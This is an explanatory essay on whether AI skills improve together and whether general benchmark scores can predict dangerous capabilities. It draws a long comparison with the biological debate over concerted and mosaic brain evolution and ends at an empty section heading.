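# Do cognitive capabilities scale together or separately, and can general benchmarks predict dangerous AI skills?

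## What would it mean for capabilities to scale together?

Developers of large AI models compare new models with earlier ones using general tests, such as exam questions, programming problems and puzzles. Developers and some government bodies also test models for a few skills that could help someone do severe harm, chiefly work on biological weapons and cyberattacks. General tests are mostly cheap, but a test of biological skill may need human volunteers, experts to grade their work and sometimes a laboratory. If models that score higher on general tests are always better at the dangerous skills too, general scores could stand in for the expensive tests. Otherwise, a model with an unremarkable general score could have a dangerous skill that nobody has tested for.

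Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with his own company's figures and some reservations. Kaplan points out that perplexity depends only on pre-training, the first, broad stage of training on large amounts of data, and not on the later reinforcement learning in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have different skills by the time anyone uses them.

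### Capabilities and the tests for them

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a system as having a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This definition separates competence (what the system can do) from performance (what it does in a particular test). A model may fail a chemistry test because it lacks the chemistry knowledge, or because the tester gave it a clumsy prompt, no calculator and too little computing time. Elicitation is the work researchers do to get a model to show its full ability.

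In practice, people mostly infer a model's capabilities from its success at tasks that seem to require them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this approach as lacking rigour and proposes, as one remedy, specifying the inputs a capability covers. A model f has capability g over a domain A if, for inputs in A, its outputs roughly match those of g, a function that does the task properly. A model might then be capable of adding three-digit numbers but not thirty-digit ones, which is a narrower claim than "it can add" but one that a tester can check.

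A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A dangerous capability evaluation tests directly whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. It may look exactly like a benchmark, with questions about viruses instead of history. But according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, so the evaluator also has to work out what the model adds to the tools a particular person already has. In an example from a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The evaluators then measure the model's uplift, which is how much access raises the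 success rate.

The danger a skill poses depends partly on what else is needed to cause harm. Enriching uranium, for example, takes centrifuges, which a model doesn't supply however well it explains the process. So even if all skills improved together, danger could rise more in some fields than in others, and a general score that predicted skill well would leave part of the risk unmeasured.

### Lockstep and independent scaling

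Here, "to scale" means to change along with some overall quantity. For a brain, that quantity is total size. For an AI model, it may be the number of adjustable values in the model, the amount of computation used to train it, or its score on a general test.

Lockstep scaling means that every part or skill keeps a fixed relation to the overall quantity. Suppose that the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, followed one rule across all mammals:

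part = a × whole^b

Biologists call a rule of this kind an allometry, and on logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope b. Under such a rule, the size of a species' neocortex could be calculated from the size of its brain. The relation can be fixed without being proportional. If b is 1.2, for example, a brain twice as large has a neocortex about 2.3 times as large, so the neocortex takes up a greater share of the larger brain, but the scaling is still lockstep. Scaling would be independent if the neocortex grew in one group of species while the rest of the brain stayed the same size. Biologists call lockstep scaling concerted evolution and independent scaling mosaic evolution. Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021) explain in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration* that biologists on both sides accept that brains show some of each, but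 disagree about which dominates and why.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clear case of independent scaling in AI. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives it as an example because it was superhuman at Go but it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. If AI capabilities scaled in lockstep, a developer who made a model better at predicting text would also make it better at translation, arithmetic and chemistry, each by a predictable amount.

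*AI Cartography* (2026) turns the two extremes into statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures a different ability, and no two abilities are correlated. In the other, a single ability accounts for all the correlations between benchmark scores.

### Four invented models

Most of the useful terms describe cases between those extremes, and a few made-up numbers are enough to explain them. In this example, one developer released four models a year apart and gave each of them three tests, scored in percent.

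| Model | Science | Coding | Virology | Virology score predicted from science | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (year 1) | 20 | 35 | 10 | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| B (year 2) | 40 | 40 | 16 | 13.6 | +2.4 |
| C (year 3) | 60 | 50 | 14 | 16.4 | −2.4 |
| D (year 4) | 80 | 65 | 20 | 19.2 | +0.8 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). For science and virology, the calculation multiplies each model's distance from the average science score, 50, by its distance from the average virology score, 15. Model A's product is −30 × −5, or 150, and the four models' products add up to 280. The largest total possible for scores with this much spread is about 322, so the correlation is 280/322, or 0.87. The correlation is 0.98 between science and coding and 0.85 between coding and virology.

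Analysts often use ranks instead of raw scores, because benchmark scores tend to rise unevenly and level off near the top. The rank correlation between science and virology is 0.80, since B and C swap places.

The straight line that best predicts the virology score from the science score is 8 + 0.14 × the science score. Model B scored 2.4 points higher on virology than the line predicts, and model C scored 2.4 points lower. These gaps between actual and predicted scores are called residuals. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and variance explained is the share of it that a prediction accounts for. The squared distances of the virology scores from their mean add up to 52, and the squared residuals add up to 12.8, so the science score explains about 75% of the variance in virology (1 − 12.8/52).

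That would be a good predictor for many purposes. But someone who knew only the science scores would have expected C to score 2.8 points higher than B on virology, and it scored 2 points lower.

Part of any residual is due to chance. If the virology test had only 100 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 15% by three or four points, and we couldn't tell whether B was really better at virology. From here on, we assume the test was long enough to tell.

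A principal component combines all three columns into one. To calculate it, we express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, so that the tests are on the same scale. We then find the weighted sum of the three that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The weights are 0.59 for science, 0.58 for coding and 0.56 for virology, and this first component captures 93% of the variance. The four models score −2.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 2.5 on it. C scores higher than B, and the component doesn't show that B is ahead in one of the three skills.

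A large first component can be misleading. With three unrelated tests, the first component would still explain at least a third of the variance, and with only four models, chance would usually push its share well above that. Analysts therefore compare their components with those from random data that has the same number of models and tests, a check called parallel analysis.

A general factor is a close relative of the first component. It is a single statistical dimension, usually written g, that accounts for much of what many tests share. In the simplest version each standardised score is

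score = loading × g + residual

where the loading expresses how strongly that test depends on g, and the residual is whatever belongs to that test alone. If the equation holds, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 1 for science, 0.98 for coding and 0.87 for virology reproduce all three correlations in the invented data. (A loading of exactly 1 is an accident of tidy numbers.) The practical difference is that a principal component sums up whole scores, including what is peculiar to each test, while a factor is an estimate of the shared part only.

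### Correlation, rate and cause

"Do these skills scale together?" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another:

- Are the skills correlated across a population of models or species?
- Do they improve at the same rate over time?
- Do they share a cause?

Across the invented models, scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and find it in human test scores too.

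The scores rose at different rates in percentage points, with science gaining 60 in three years and virology 10. The correlation of 0.87 does not reflect this difference, because the calculation divides out the size of the changes. If every virology score were multiplied by four, the rise would be 40 points and the correlation would still be 0.87. It is also unclear what an equal rate would be, since ten points on a hard test may be a bigger step than sixty on an easy one. Comparing rates requires a common scale, which percentages on different tests do not provide.

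A wide spread of release dates can also produce a correlation by itself. The notes to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* warn that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Here D beats A at everything, but B and C, released a year apart, rank in one order on science and coding and in the opposite order on virology. A safety team deciding whether its next model needs a virology test is comparing models with closer release dates, like B and C, so a correlation that comes mainly from the gap between A and D is less useful than it seems.

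The question about cause is the hardest, because quite different histories would produce the same twelve scores. The developer may have trained each model with more computing power, which improved every skill. Or it may have had three teams, one for each subject, and given all three more money every year. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them.

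Psychologists have the same difficulty with g, the general factor in intelligence tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes a "reflective" factor, a real attribute that causes the test scores, from a "formative" one, which results from the scores much as a price index results from prices. The equation for g fits either reading. Test scores could also correlate without any general ability. In the sampling model, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews, any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. For example, a science test and a virology test both require an AI model to read the question. Finally, a factor describes differences between individuals, but researchers commonly take it for something at work inside each one. *Psychometric Network Analysis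 of the Hungarian WAIS* identifies this step in the theory of general intelligence. A factor computed across four models is not, on its own, evidence of a component inside model D.

The reason the scores rise together matters even to someone who only wants to predict virology scores, because the next developer may train its model differently. Suppose it takes model D and trains it further on only virology papers. If one ability lies behind all three tests and is the only thing training can raise, science and coding scores should rise too, and the general score will give some warning. If the skills rose together only because three teams had growing budgets, the virology score will jump, the other two won't change, and the line fitted to A through D will predict a virology score that is too low. Running that experiment would also give far better evidence about the cause than adding more models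 to the table.

### Why compare AI models with brains?

Biologists have already had this argument about brains, the other well-measured case in which many parts, and the abilities that depend on them, vary with overall size. They have had brain-region volumes for many species for decades, and Avin and colleagues note that both the concerted and the mosaic camps have at times found support in the same data. Regions might grow together because shared developmental processes, such as the timing of neuron birth, set their sizes jointly. Or they might depend on one another to work, so that natural selection keeps them in proportion although each could vary alone. The volumes cannot show which explanation is right, for much the same reason that the twelve invented scores cannot.

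The comparison has limits. An anatomist can weigh a brain region, but researchers know a language model's virology skill only through tests. A region's volume is also not an ability, and a bigger region doesn't necessarily work better. And an AI developer can choose to make its next model good at biology, whereas natural selection involves no such planning.

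## Do brain regions enlarge together across species?

Both sides of this debate have relied on the same measurements. Heinz Stephan, Heiko Frahm, Georg Baron and their colleagues measured the volumes of the main brain regions in many insectivores (shrews, moles, hedgehogs and similar animals), primates and bats. One pair of researchers used these data to argue that brain regions enlarge together, and five years later another pair used them to argue that natural selection often enlarges some regions without enlarging the rest.

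### The case for lockstep

Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, analysed 131 species and found that total brain size predicted the sizes of the brain's regions very well, from the medulla at the base up to the forebrain. Willemet (2012), in *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures*, reports that total size explains more than 96% of the variance in their sizes. As brains get bigger, the neocortex takes up more of the total and the medulla takes up less, both at predictable rates.

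The olfactory bulbs, which process smell, are the main exception. Willemet reanalysed an expanded version of the data, with 376 species and 11 regions. The first principal component explained 95% of the variance and depended heavily on every region except the olfactory bulbs, which dominated the second component.

Finlay and Darlington also proposed a cause. Brain regions in an embryo make their neurons at different times, in much the same order across mammals. Their timing data covered 51 structures in seven species, according to *A Neural Network Model to Translate Brain Developmental Events across Mammalian Species*. The neocortex and cerebellum produce neurons for longer than the medulla does. Charvet (2017) notes that this difference is easier to see in slow-developing mammals such as primates than in mice and rats, where the events happen closer together. If evolution lengthens the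 whole schedule, the regions that finish late gain the most neurons. Biologists call this idea "late equals large".

A simplified calculation shows why that would produce an allometry. Suppose the cells that will supply each region double at a steady rate, ten times for the medulla and twelve times for the neocortex. If the schedule becomes a quarter longer, the medulla gets 12.5 doublings and the neocortex gets 15, so the medulla ends up 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as large and the neocortex 2^3, or 8, times as large. However much the schedule is stretched, neocortex size scales as medulla size raised to the power 12/10, or 1.2. (Real schedules are messier because cells drop out of the cycle as they turn into neurons.) One mutation that lengthened the schedule could therefore enlarge every region while changing the brain's proportions predictably.

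On this account, selection for almost any ability would most likely enlarge the whole brain, apart from its olfactory parts. If monkeys were selected for better vision, for example, their cerebellum would grow too. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001), in *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, suggested that even a large neocortex could have started as a by-product of such growth, with animals putting it to use later. That is a much stronger claim than the correlation it rests on. As Willemet (2020) points out in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, Finlay and Darlington observed a correlation between timing and enlargement, and hypothesised that timing was the cause.

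The pattern has held up well outside the original sample. Yopak and colleagues (2010), in *A conserved pattern of brain scaling from sharks to primates*, found it in sharks and their relatives. Each region had its own slope against total brain mass, steepest for the cerebellum and the telencephalon (the front division of the brain, which in mammals includes the neocortex). The olfactory bulbs were again the exception. The pattern also appears on a smaller scale within species. *Mapping behavioural evolution onto brain evolution* (2011) reports that the brains of individual pigs, minks and laboratory mice differ from one another in much the way that the brains of different species do.

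So the pattern is not specific to Stephan's sample, but the shark data are weaker evidence about its cause. Yopak and colleagues describe a brain plan that lets neural mass change in response to ecology and ancestry without harming basic functions, which is compatible with a large role for natural selection.

### What 96% leaves over

A predictor that explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of volume can still leave large differences in volume unexplained, because a small difference in logarithms can correspond to a large difference in volume.

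Even if brain size explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of a region's volume across species, two species with equally large brains could differ sixfold in the size of that region. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the region's volume has a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical species is about ten times above or below the middle of the range. The 4% of variance that brain size doesn't explain is then 0.04, which gives the residuals a standard deviation of 0.2. A typical species therefore has a region about 1.6 times (10^0.2) larger or smaller than its brain size predicts. If one species is two residual standard deviations above the prediction and another with the same brain size is two below it, they are 0.8 apart on the log scale, which is a factor of about 6.3 in volume.

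According to Willemet, Finlay and Darlington regarded two- to threefold differences as consistent with their hypothesis. The example above falls within that range, since a species two standard deviations over the line has 2.5 times the predicted volume. The neuroscientist Georg Striedter, whom Willemet quotes, agreed that most species differences fall within those limits and called lockstep scaling a general principle that holds "most of the time but not always". A threefold difference is small compared with the full range of mammal brain sizes, which differ by a factor of about 100,000, but it could be the main thing worth knowing about a particular animal.

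That enormous range also raises the percentage. If a study had the same scatter of 0.2 around the line but covered only species with fairly similar brains, brain size by itself might give the region a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of nearly 1. Brain size would then explain 0.04 of the total variance of 0.08, or half, even though the line would predict each species exactly as well as before. Comparing the 96% for mammals with the 86% that Willemet quotes for cichlid fish therefore means little. The researchers who studied the cichlids concluded that brain regions mostly changed independently. Comparing AI models released far apart in time inflates correlations in the same way.

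### How the same volumes gave two answers

Robert Barton and Paul Harvey published the opposing case in 2000. They compared the neocortex with the rest of the brain instead of with the whole brain, and found that primates have about five times as much neocortex as insectivores with the same amount of other brain tissue. Willemet considers both this fivefold gap and the 96% figure real, and they are easier to reconcile than they seem.

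Suppose two hypothetical animals each have 10 millilitres of brain outside the neocortex, but the first has 2 millilitres of neocortex and the second has 10. Relative to the rest of the brain, the second animal's neocortex is five times as large. The difference is smaller relative to the whole brain, because the extra neocortex also increases the size of the whole brain, from 12 millilitres to 20. If neocortex volume scales with whole-brain volume with an exponent of 1.2, a brain 1.67 times as large should have a neocortex about 1.85 times as large. The remaining difference is 5/1.85, or about 2.7-fold, which is within the margin that Finlay and Darlington allowed.

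Total brain size can still explain about 95% of the variance despite such a gap. Suppose half the species in a sample resemble the first animal, half resemble the second, and a line runs midway between the two groups. Every species is then about 0.22 from the line in logarithms, so the unexplained variance is 0.22 squared, or a little under 0.05. If the total variance is 1, as before, that is about 5% of it.

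Biologists would say that the two animals belong to different grades. Robert Martin, a biological anthropologist, uses the term for groups of species that have similar exponents (b) but different coefficients (a) in the equation part = a × whole^b. Their lines on logarithmic axes are therefore nearly parallel.

Fitting a single line through two grades can also give the wrong slope. Suppose the neocortex scales with an exponent of 1.1 within insectivores and within primates, but the primate line is five times higher, or 0.7 in base-10 logarithms. Suppose also that the average primate has about 30 times as much brain outside the neocortex as the average insectivore, or 1.5 in logarithms. The line joining the two group averages then has a slope of 1.1 + 0.7/1.5, or nearly 1.6. A line fitted to all the species will have a slope between 1.1 and 1.6, and a jump that happened once, early in primate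 evolution, will look like a steady tendency for bigger brains to have disproportionately more neocortex. Supporters of independent scaling think much of the difference in growth between regions is an artefact of this kind. Finlay and Darlington have repeatedly denied that grade shifts are important.

Shared ancestry is also a problem, because two dozen monkey species that inherited a large neocortex from one ancestor should not count as two dozen pieces of evidence. The standard remedy, independent contrasts, compares the two branches at each fork in the family tree. Each comparison covers only what has changed since that fork, so an old jump in size counts once, at the fork where it happened. An analyst can then test whether changes in one region go with changes in another when the rest of the brain is held constant.

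Barton and Harvey found that brain regions with strong anatomical connections to each other had changed in size together, independently of changes elsewhere. Avin and colleagues give vision and smell as examples. The parts of the visual pathway, from the eye through a relay in the thalamus to the visual cortex, tend to evolve together, and so do the olfactory bulbs and the olfactory cortex, but the two systems have no consistent relation to each other. This finding is compatible with large-scale joint change. Stout (2001), in a commentary on Finlay's work, found that parts of the visual system varied together in primates, and still agreed that large-scale joint change had dominated the evolution of brain size in mammals.

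In his own analysis, Willemet used independent contrasts and took each group of mammals separately. He compared the neocortex and hippocampus with a core made up of the medulla, midbrain, diencephalon (which includes the thalamus) and striatum, so that neither was compared with itself. The exponents below are his. The other columns show what each exponent implies if the core becomes ten times as large.

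| Group | Neocortex exponent | Neocortex grows | Hippocampus exponent | Hippocampus grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insectivores | 1.14 | 14-fold | 0.90 | 8-fold |
| Lemurs and other prosimians | 1.12 | 13-fold | 0.98 | 9-fold |
| Monkeys and apes | 1.32 | 21-fold | 0.98 | 9-fold |
| Carnivores | 1.30 | 20-fold | 0.94 | 9-fold |
| Vesper bats | 1.17 | 15-fold | 1.33 | 21-fold |

The hippocampus exponent for vesper bats is very uncertain (it could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.54), and the differences between regions within that family were not statistically significant. However, the neocortex exponent did differ significantly between groups. This difference between groups is a bigger problem for a universal rule than grades are, because it means the lines are not parallel.

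Willemet concludes that mammals share no common rule for how brain regions enlarge together, but that some groups have rules of their own. Among monkeys and apes, a single component explains 84% of the variance in brain proportions, and species line up along it by brain size. Among vesper bats, the first component explains only 35%. He suspects that species in groups without a strong shared pattern live in more varied ways. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species*, a 2023 study of primates, places humans at the far end of trends that run through the whole order, including the disproportionate growth of one part of the cerebellum. If that is right, much of what seems special about the human brain could come from regions scaling together within primates, an unusual group.

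### Shared development or shared work?

A single change to the embryo's growth schedule could enlarge both the neocortex and the cerebellum in a lineage, which biologists call developmental constraint. Separate mutations could also enlarge each region while selection keeps the two in proportion, which they call functional constraint.

*Brain evolution and development* (Montgomery, Mundy and Barton, 2016; the same Barton cited earlier) argues that selection on connected systems also produces much of the joint change in brain regions, so selection may be responsible for a large part of the 96% of variance. The paper calls it a common misconception to attribute that 96% to development and only the remaining 4% to selection on particular regions. The residuals show where regions have changed separately, but not why the rest changed together.

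Genetic evidence distinguishes between the explanations better, because a shared mechanism implies shared genes. Montgomery and colleagues cite a genome-mapping study that found little or no genetic covariance between brain regions, and work on stickleback fish in which the genetic correlations between regions were significantly below 1. Breeding experiments on single traits give similar evidence. Evolution seems to have had access to both mutations that affect the whole brain and mutations that affect particular regions. Variants of *ASPM*, which regulates how embryonic brain cells divide, have evolved along with brain mass in primates, and mice without the gene keep a fairly normal brain layout. The human gene *ARHGAP11B*, however, acts on the developing cortex in particular.

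Avin and colleagues, who include Montgomery, admit a gap in this argument. Genetic studies within a species measure the variation that exists now, much of which may be slightly harmful and disappearing. The mutations that made species different from one another could instead have affected the whole brain, and a survey of living mice would miss them.

Neuron counts are stronger evidence against "late equals large". Under that hypothesis, the neocortex takes up more of a large brain because it had longer to make neurons, so its share of the brain's neurons should rise too. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples of it. Their data show that the ratio of neurons in the neocortex to neurons in the cerebellum stays fairly constant across species, while the ratio of the two regions'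 volumes varies a lot.

This is possible because volume also depends on how tightly the neurons are packed. In a hypothetical example, both regions end up with ten times as many neurons, but density falls to a quarter of its original value in the neocortex and only to four fifths in the cerebellum. The neocortex then becomes 40 times as large and the cerebellum 12.5 times as large, even though the number of neurons rose by the same factor in both.

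Within the neocortex, Montgomery and colleagues similarly report that the frontal part takes up more of the cortex in larger brains without a matching rise in its share of neurons. Charvet and others have argued that the cortex still fits the "late equals large" hypothesis, since the back of the cortex matures late and has the highest density of neurons. Montgomery and colleagues answer that the back takes up a smaller share of the cortex in larger brains, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for volume.

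Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who did much of the neuron counting, draw a milder conclusion. Their 2014 paper, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species from six groups and describes lockstep scaling with group-specific departures, chiefly in primates, insectivores and even-toed hoofed mammals. The cortex and cerebellum gained neurons together. The olfactory bulb again fits the pattern less well. *Greater addition of neurons to the olfactory bulb* reports that it gains neurons faster than the cortex does in insectivores, at the same rate in rodents and their relatives, and independently of the cortex in primates. The counts are therefore consistent with much of the lockstep scaling, but they undermine the proposed reason for it.

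The growth schedule has also turned out to be less rigid than it would be if every stage stretched by the same amount. Montgomery and colleagues object that the timing models rest on an incomplete dataset from only 18 species, and that the underlying correlations between developmental events are often moderate or weaker. Paolino, Haines and colleagues found in *Non-uniform temporal scaling of developmental processes in the mammalian cortex* (2023) that different processes in the cortex stretch by different amounts. Yamauchi, Sheu and colleagues, in *Interspecific diversity in the neuronal composition of the mammalian cortex* (2026), trace differences between species in the mix of cortical neurons to shifts in when those neurons form. Finlay and Darlington seem to have been right that timing matters a great deal, but if the timing of one process can evolve without the others, changes in timing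 can also let one region enlarge separately from the rest.

### Simulating both explanations

Avin and colleagues instead built a simulation in which they could set each kind of constraint directly. The simulated animals have brains with three components. Each component has a benefit and a drawback, and can change by mutation.

The setting D is developmental coupling. At D = 1 a mutation changes all the components together, and at D = 0 each changes separately. The setting F is functional interdependence, or how much each component's usefulness depends on the others. The researchers also varied the ratio of benefit to cost, the size of mutations and, in some runs, the limits on total brain size. They measured how unequal a brain's components had become by taking the natural logarithm of the largest component divided by the smallest. This is 0 when all three are equal and about 0.7 when the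 largest is twice the size of the smallest. In the basic experiment, the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, with populations of 100 animals evolving for 100 generations.

Weaker developmental coupling (lower D) led to more uneven brains. But at every value of D below 1, raising the interdependence between components (F) made them evolve together more closely. With no developmental coupling (D = 0), strong interdependence could still keep brains fairly even. A biologist who had only the final volumes of those brains would see lockstep scaling and might well wrongly infer a shared growth mechanism.

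They then made the types compete, starting with 100 animals each at D = 0, D = 0.5 and D = 1. When benefits averaged 1.5 times costs, uncoupled brains tended to win if F was low, and coupled brains if F was high. Coupled brains did better when the ratio of benefits to costs was very high (2) and, less obviously, when it was very low (0.5), probably because a coupled brain can shrink everywhere at once. The half-coupled type rarely won. Limits on total brain size helped the uncoupled type, since an animal near the limit may have to take tissue from one region to enlarge another. When the environment kept changing, different types coexisted for 62 generations on average.

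The simulation contains no measurements of real brains, so it can't show how strongly any real brain is coupled, though its main result doesn't depend on that. Avin and colleagues also argue that coupling is itself an adaptation, which selection can strengthen or weaken as conditions change. That claim has weaker support, because each competing animal was assigned one of three preset values of D. The runs show which value spreads, but not how a lineage would evolve from one value to another.

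### Where the two sides now agree

The two camps have always agreed in part. In their 2001 reply to critics, Finlay and colleagues wrote that they were "making no case for exclusivity". They accepted that selection sometimes acts on particular regions but thought it a minor factor. Supporters of independent scaling never ruled out shared development, but expected it to result from selection for brains whose parts work together. The other side has moved towards this view. According to Avin and colleagues, most defenders of developmental coupling now describe it as something that evolved because it was useful, whereas they once described it as a limit on what evolution could do.

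Most people on both sides now accept that total brain size predicts most of the variation in region size across a wide range of brains, and that groups such as primates and insectivores differ in ways that a single line cannot capture. Bertrand and Krubitzer (2025), in *The functional adaptations of mammalian brain structures through a behavioural ecology lens*, argue that the two models are compatible because they apply at different taxonomic levels. Striedter had similarly suggested that independent change is more common between distantly related groups than between close relatives.

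However, even closely related animals do not always follow a single scaling relationship. *Optic tectum size correlates positively with eye size*, a 2025 study of Asiatic toads, compared the size of the eye with that of the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that receives the eye's signals. Populations with larger eyes had a larger optic tectum, but the two sizes were not linked among individuals within a population. If a common growth process tied them together, we would expect to see the link among individuals too.

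*Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* (Houle, Larouche and Cloutier, 2026) scanned 77 young axolotls, a kind of salamander, between 10 and 28 days after hatching. Each region's volume broadly followed that of the whole brain. The olfactory bulbs and optic tectum grew faster than the rest of the brain at first, then kept pace with it. Houle and colleagues think both kinds of constraint may be at work. That is reasonable, but all the larvae came from one clutch, and the growth of siblings is only indirect evidence about evolution.

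Researchers still disagree about the cause of the shared pattern. Montgomery and colleagues think it is mainly functional, whereas Finlay and colleagues gave development the larger role. Measuring region volumes in more species is unlikely to settle the question. Montgomery and colleagues propose breeding some animals for a larger brain and others for a single larger region, and measuring the genetic correlations between regions before and after. If one growth mechanism sets the size of several regions, those regions should change size together and show strong genetic correlations. If they change together but the correlations are weak, selection has probably kept them in proportion by acting on separate genes.

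## Can one brain region or one mental ability grow on its own?

Biologists at Stockholm University have already done much of what Montgomery and colleagues proposed, using guppies. These small tropical fish mature within months. The biologists bred some lines for a larger or smaller brain, and others for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the region at the front of the brain.

### Breeding fish for one larger region

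Because researchers can't measure the brain regions of a living guppy, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, let 225 pairs produce offspring before killing the parents and measuring six regions of each brain. For every parent they calculated a residual, which is how much larger or smaller its telencephalon was than expected from the size of the rest of its brain. The offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest residuals founded the "up" lines, and the offspring of the bottom 20% founded the "down" lines. The researchers ran this procedure in three separate sets of fish, each with an unselected line for comparison.

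After four generations, the telencephalon, relative to the rest of the brain, was 10.1% larger in females bred for a large telencephalon than in females bred for a small one. In males, the difference was 9.5%. None of the other five regions differed significantly. If the regions could only change together, the relative size of the telencephalon would not have been heritable and the breeding would have had no effect.

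A non-significant difference is stronger evidence against a large change in some regions than in others. On the study's logarithmic scale, the telencephalon of up-line females was 0.046 larger. The 95% interval for the optic tectum ran from −0.023 to 0.010, so the tectum almost certainly didn't grow as much. The interval for the cerebellum ran from −0.063 to 0.054, so the cerebellum could have changed as much as the telencephalon did.

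The selection rule also favoured fish with a disproportionate telencephalon, which natural selection may rarely do. Fong and colleagues accept that such experiments show what is possible under strong selection, and that limits on space and energy could keep brain regions in proportion in the wild. Natural selection also acts on what animals do, not directly on the volume of their brain regions. An experiment that selected mice for their behaviour came closer to this. E. M. Kolb and colleagues reported in 2013 that mice bred for voluntary wheel running had larger midbrains.

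The lines bred for whole-brain size changed about as fast, with a 9% difference after two generations and 15% after five. But the large-brained guppies had fewer offspring, and Fong and colleagues found no such reduction in the telencephalon lines. Enlarging one useful region may therefore do less harm than enlarging the whole brain, although well-fed laboratory fish might not show harm that would appear in the wild.

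### Separate genes for separate parts

To find the genes behind such changes, Reinmar Hager and colleagues measured seven parts of the brain in about 10,000 mice and searched the genome for variants associated with the size of each part. According to the University of Manchester's announcement, *Compelling evidence that brain parts evolve independently* (2012), the size of each part was linked to its own set of genes and correlated very little with the size of the whole brain.

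That weak correlation is compatible with the strong one across mammals, because mouse brains, like cichlid brains, vary little in size. The search for genes detects variants with large effects most easily, so it could have missed many shared variants with tiny effects. Even so, the mice clearly had plenty of variation that natural selection could act on to change one part of the brain at a time.

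A smaller mouse study, *Genomic regulation of natural variation in cortical and noncortical brain volume*, also found that the size of the cortex and the size of the rest of the brain were linked to different genomic regions. Body weight predicted nearly 30% of the variance in the size of the rest of the brain but only about 5% for the cortex.

Both mouse studies face Avin and colleagues' objection that variation within a species may not be the kind that makes species different. Chickens help address this objection because domestic breeds have already diverged from their wild ancestor. In *The domesticated brain*, Henriksen, Johnsson and colleagues (2016) crossed the two and found separate genes for brain mass and body mass. Domestication had made the brain somewhat larger, mainly by enlarging the cerebellum.

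### Electric fishes and songbirds

Several groups of fish have separately evolved weak electric discharges, which they use to communicate and, in some groups, to navigate. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution is associated with the evolution of novel electrosensory systems* (Schumacher, Carlson and Carr, 2022) compared seven brain regions in 32 species, including members of three such groups (African mormyroids, South American knifefishes and *Synodontis* catfishes) and some of their non-electric relatives.

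Most of the variation looked like brain regions scaling together. The first principal component explained 92% of it and had a correlation of 0.99 with total brain volume. The second explained only 4.8%, but that was about 60% of what remained, and it separated the electric species from the others. All three electric groups had a larger cerebellum than non-electric fish with the same brain size. The mormyroids and knifefishes, which have an extra type of electric receptor, also had a larger hindbrain. Using only the residuals, Schumacher and colleagues could tell which kind of electric sense each of the 32 species had. They tested the rule on the same species they had used to fit it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Total brain size alone would predict most regional volumes very well but miss the enlarged regions that distinguish the electric fish.

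Cichlids, which have no electric sense, show a similar pattern. Gonzalez-Voyer, Winberg and Kolm (2009) found in *Brain structure evolution in a basal vertebrate clade* that the second component, which explained about half of the variance left after brain size, mainly reflected the dorsal medulla. They suggest that this component separates species that rely more on taste from those that rely more on sight.

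The electric-fish comparison has weak points. Only four of the species were *Synodontis*, and two groups of rays that produce electricity show no matching growth of the cerebellum. The measurements are also relative. When a fish's cerebellum grows, regions that stay the same size take up a smaller share of the brain and can look as if they have shrunk.

Brain regions can both change independently and grow together in the same lineage. Mormyrids have extremely large brains for fish. An earlier comparison of ten species, *Extreme Enlargement of the Cerebellum in a Clade of Teleost Fishes* (2018), found that regions changed independently alongside the new electric sense. All the regions later grew together as the brain reached its extreme size.

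Songbirds provide examples on a smaller scale. Two clusters of neurons, HVC and RA, control learned song. Fernando Nottebohm reported in 1981 that HVC was 99% larger and RA 76% larger in male canaries in spring, when their song is stable, than in autumn. The clusters also differ between populations. Western marsh wrens in North America sing about three times as many songs as eastern ones, and in 1984 Nottebohm and two colleagues found that the western wrens' clusters were roughly a third larger. Biologists widely accept that small circuits like these can change independently, but they argue more about whether major regions such as the cerebellum, which serve many functions, can do so.

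### Does ability follow size?

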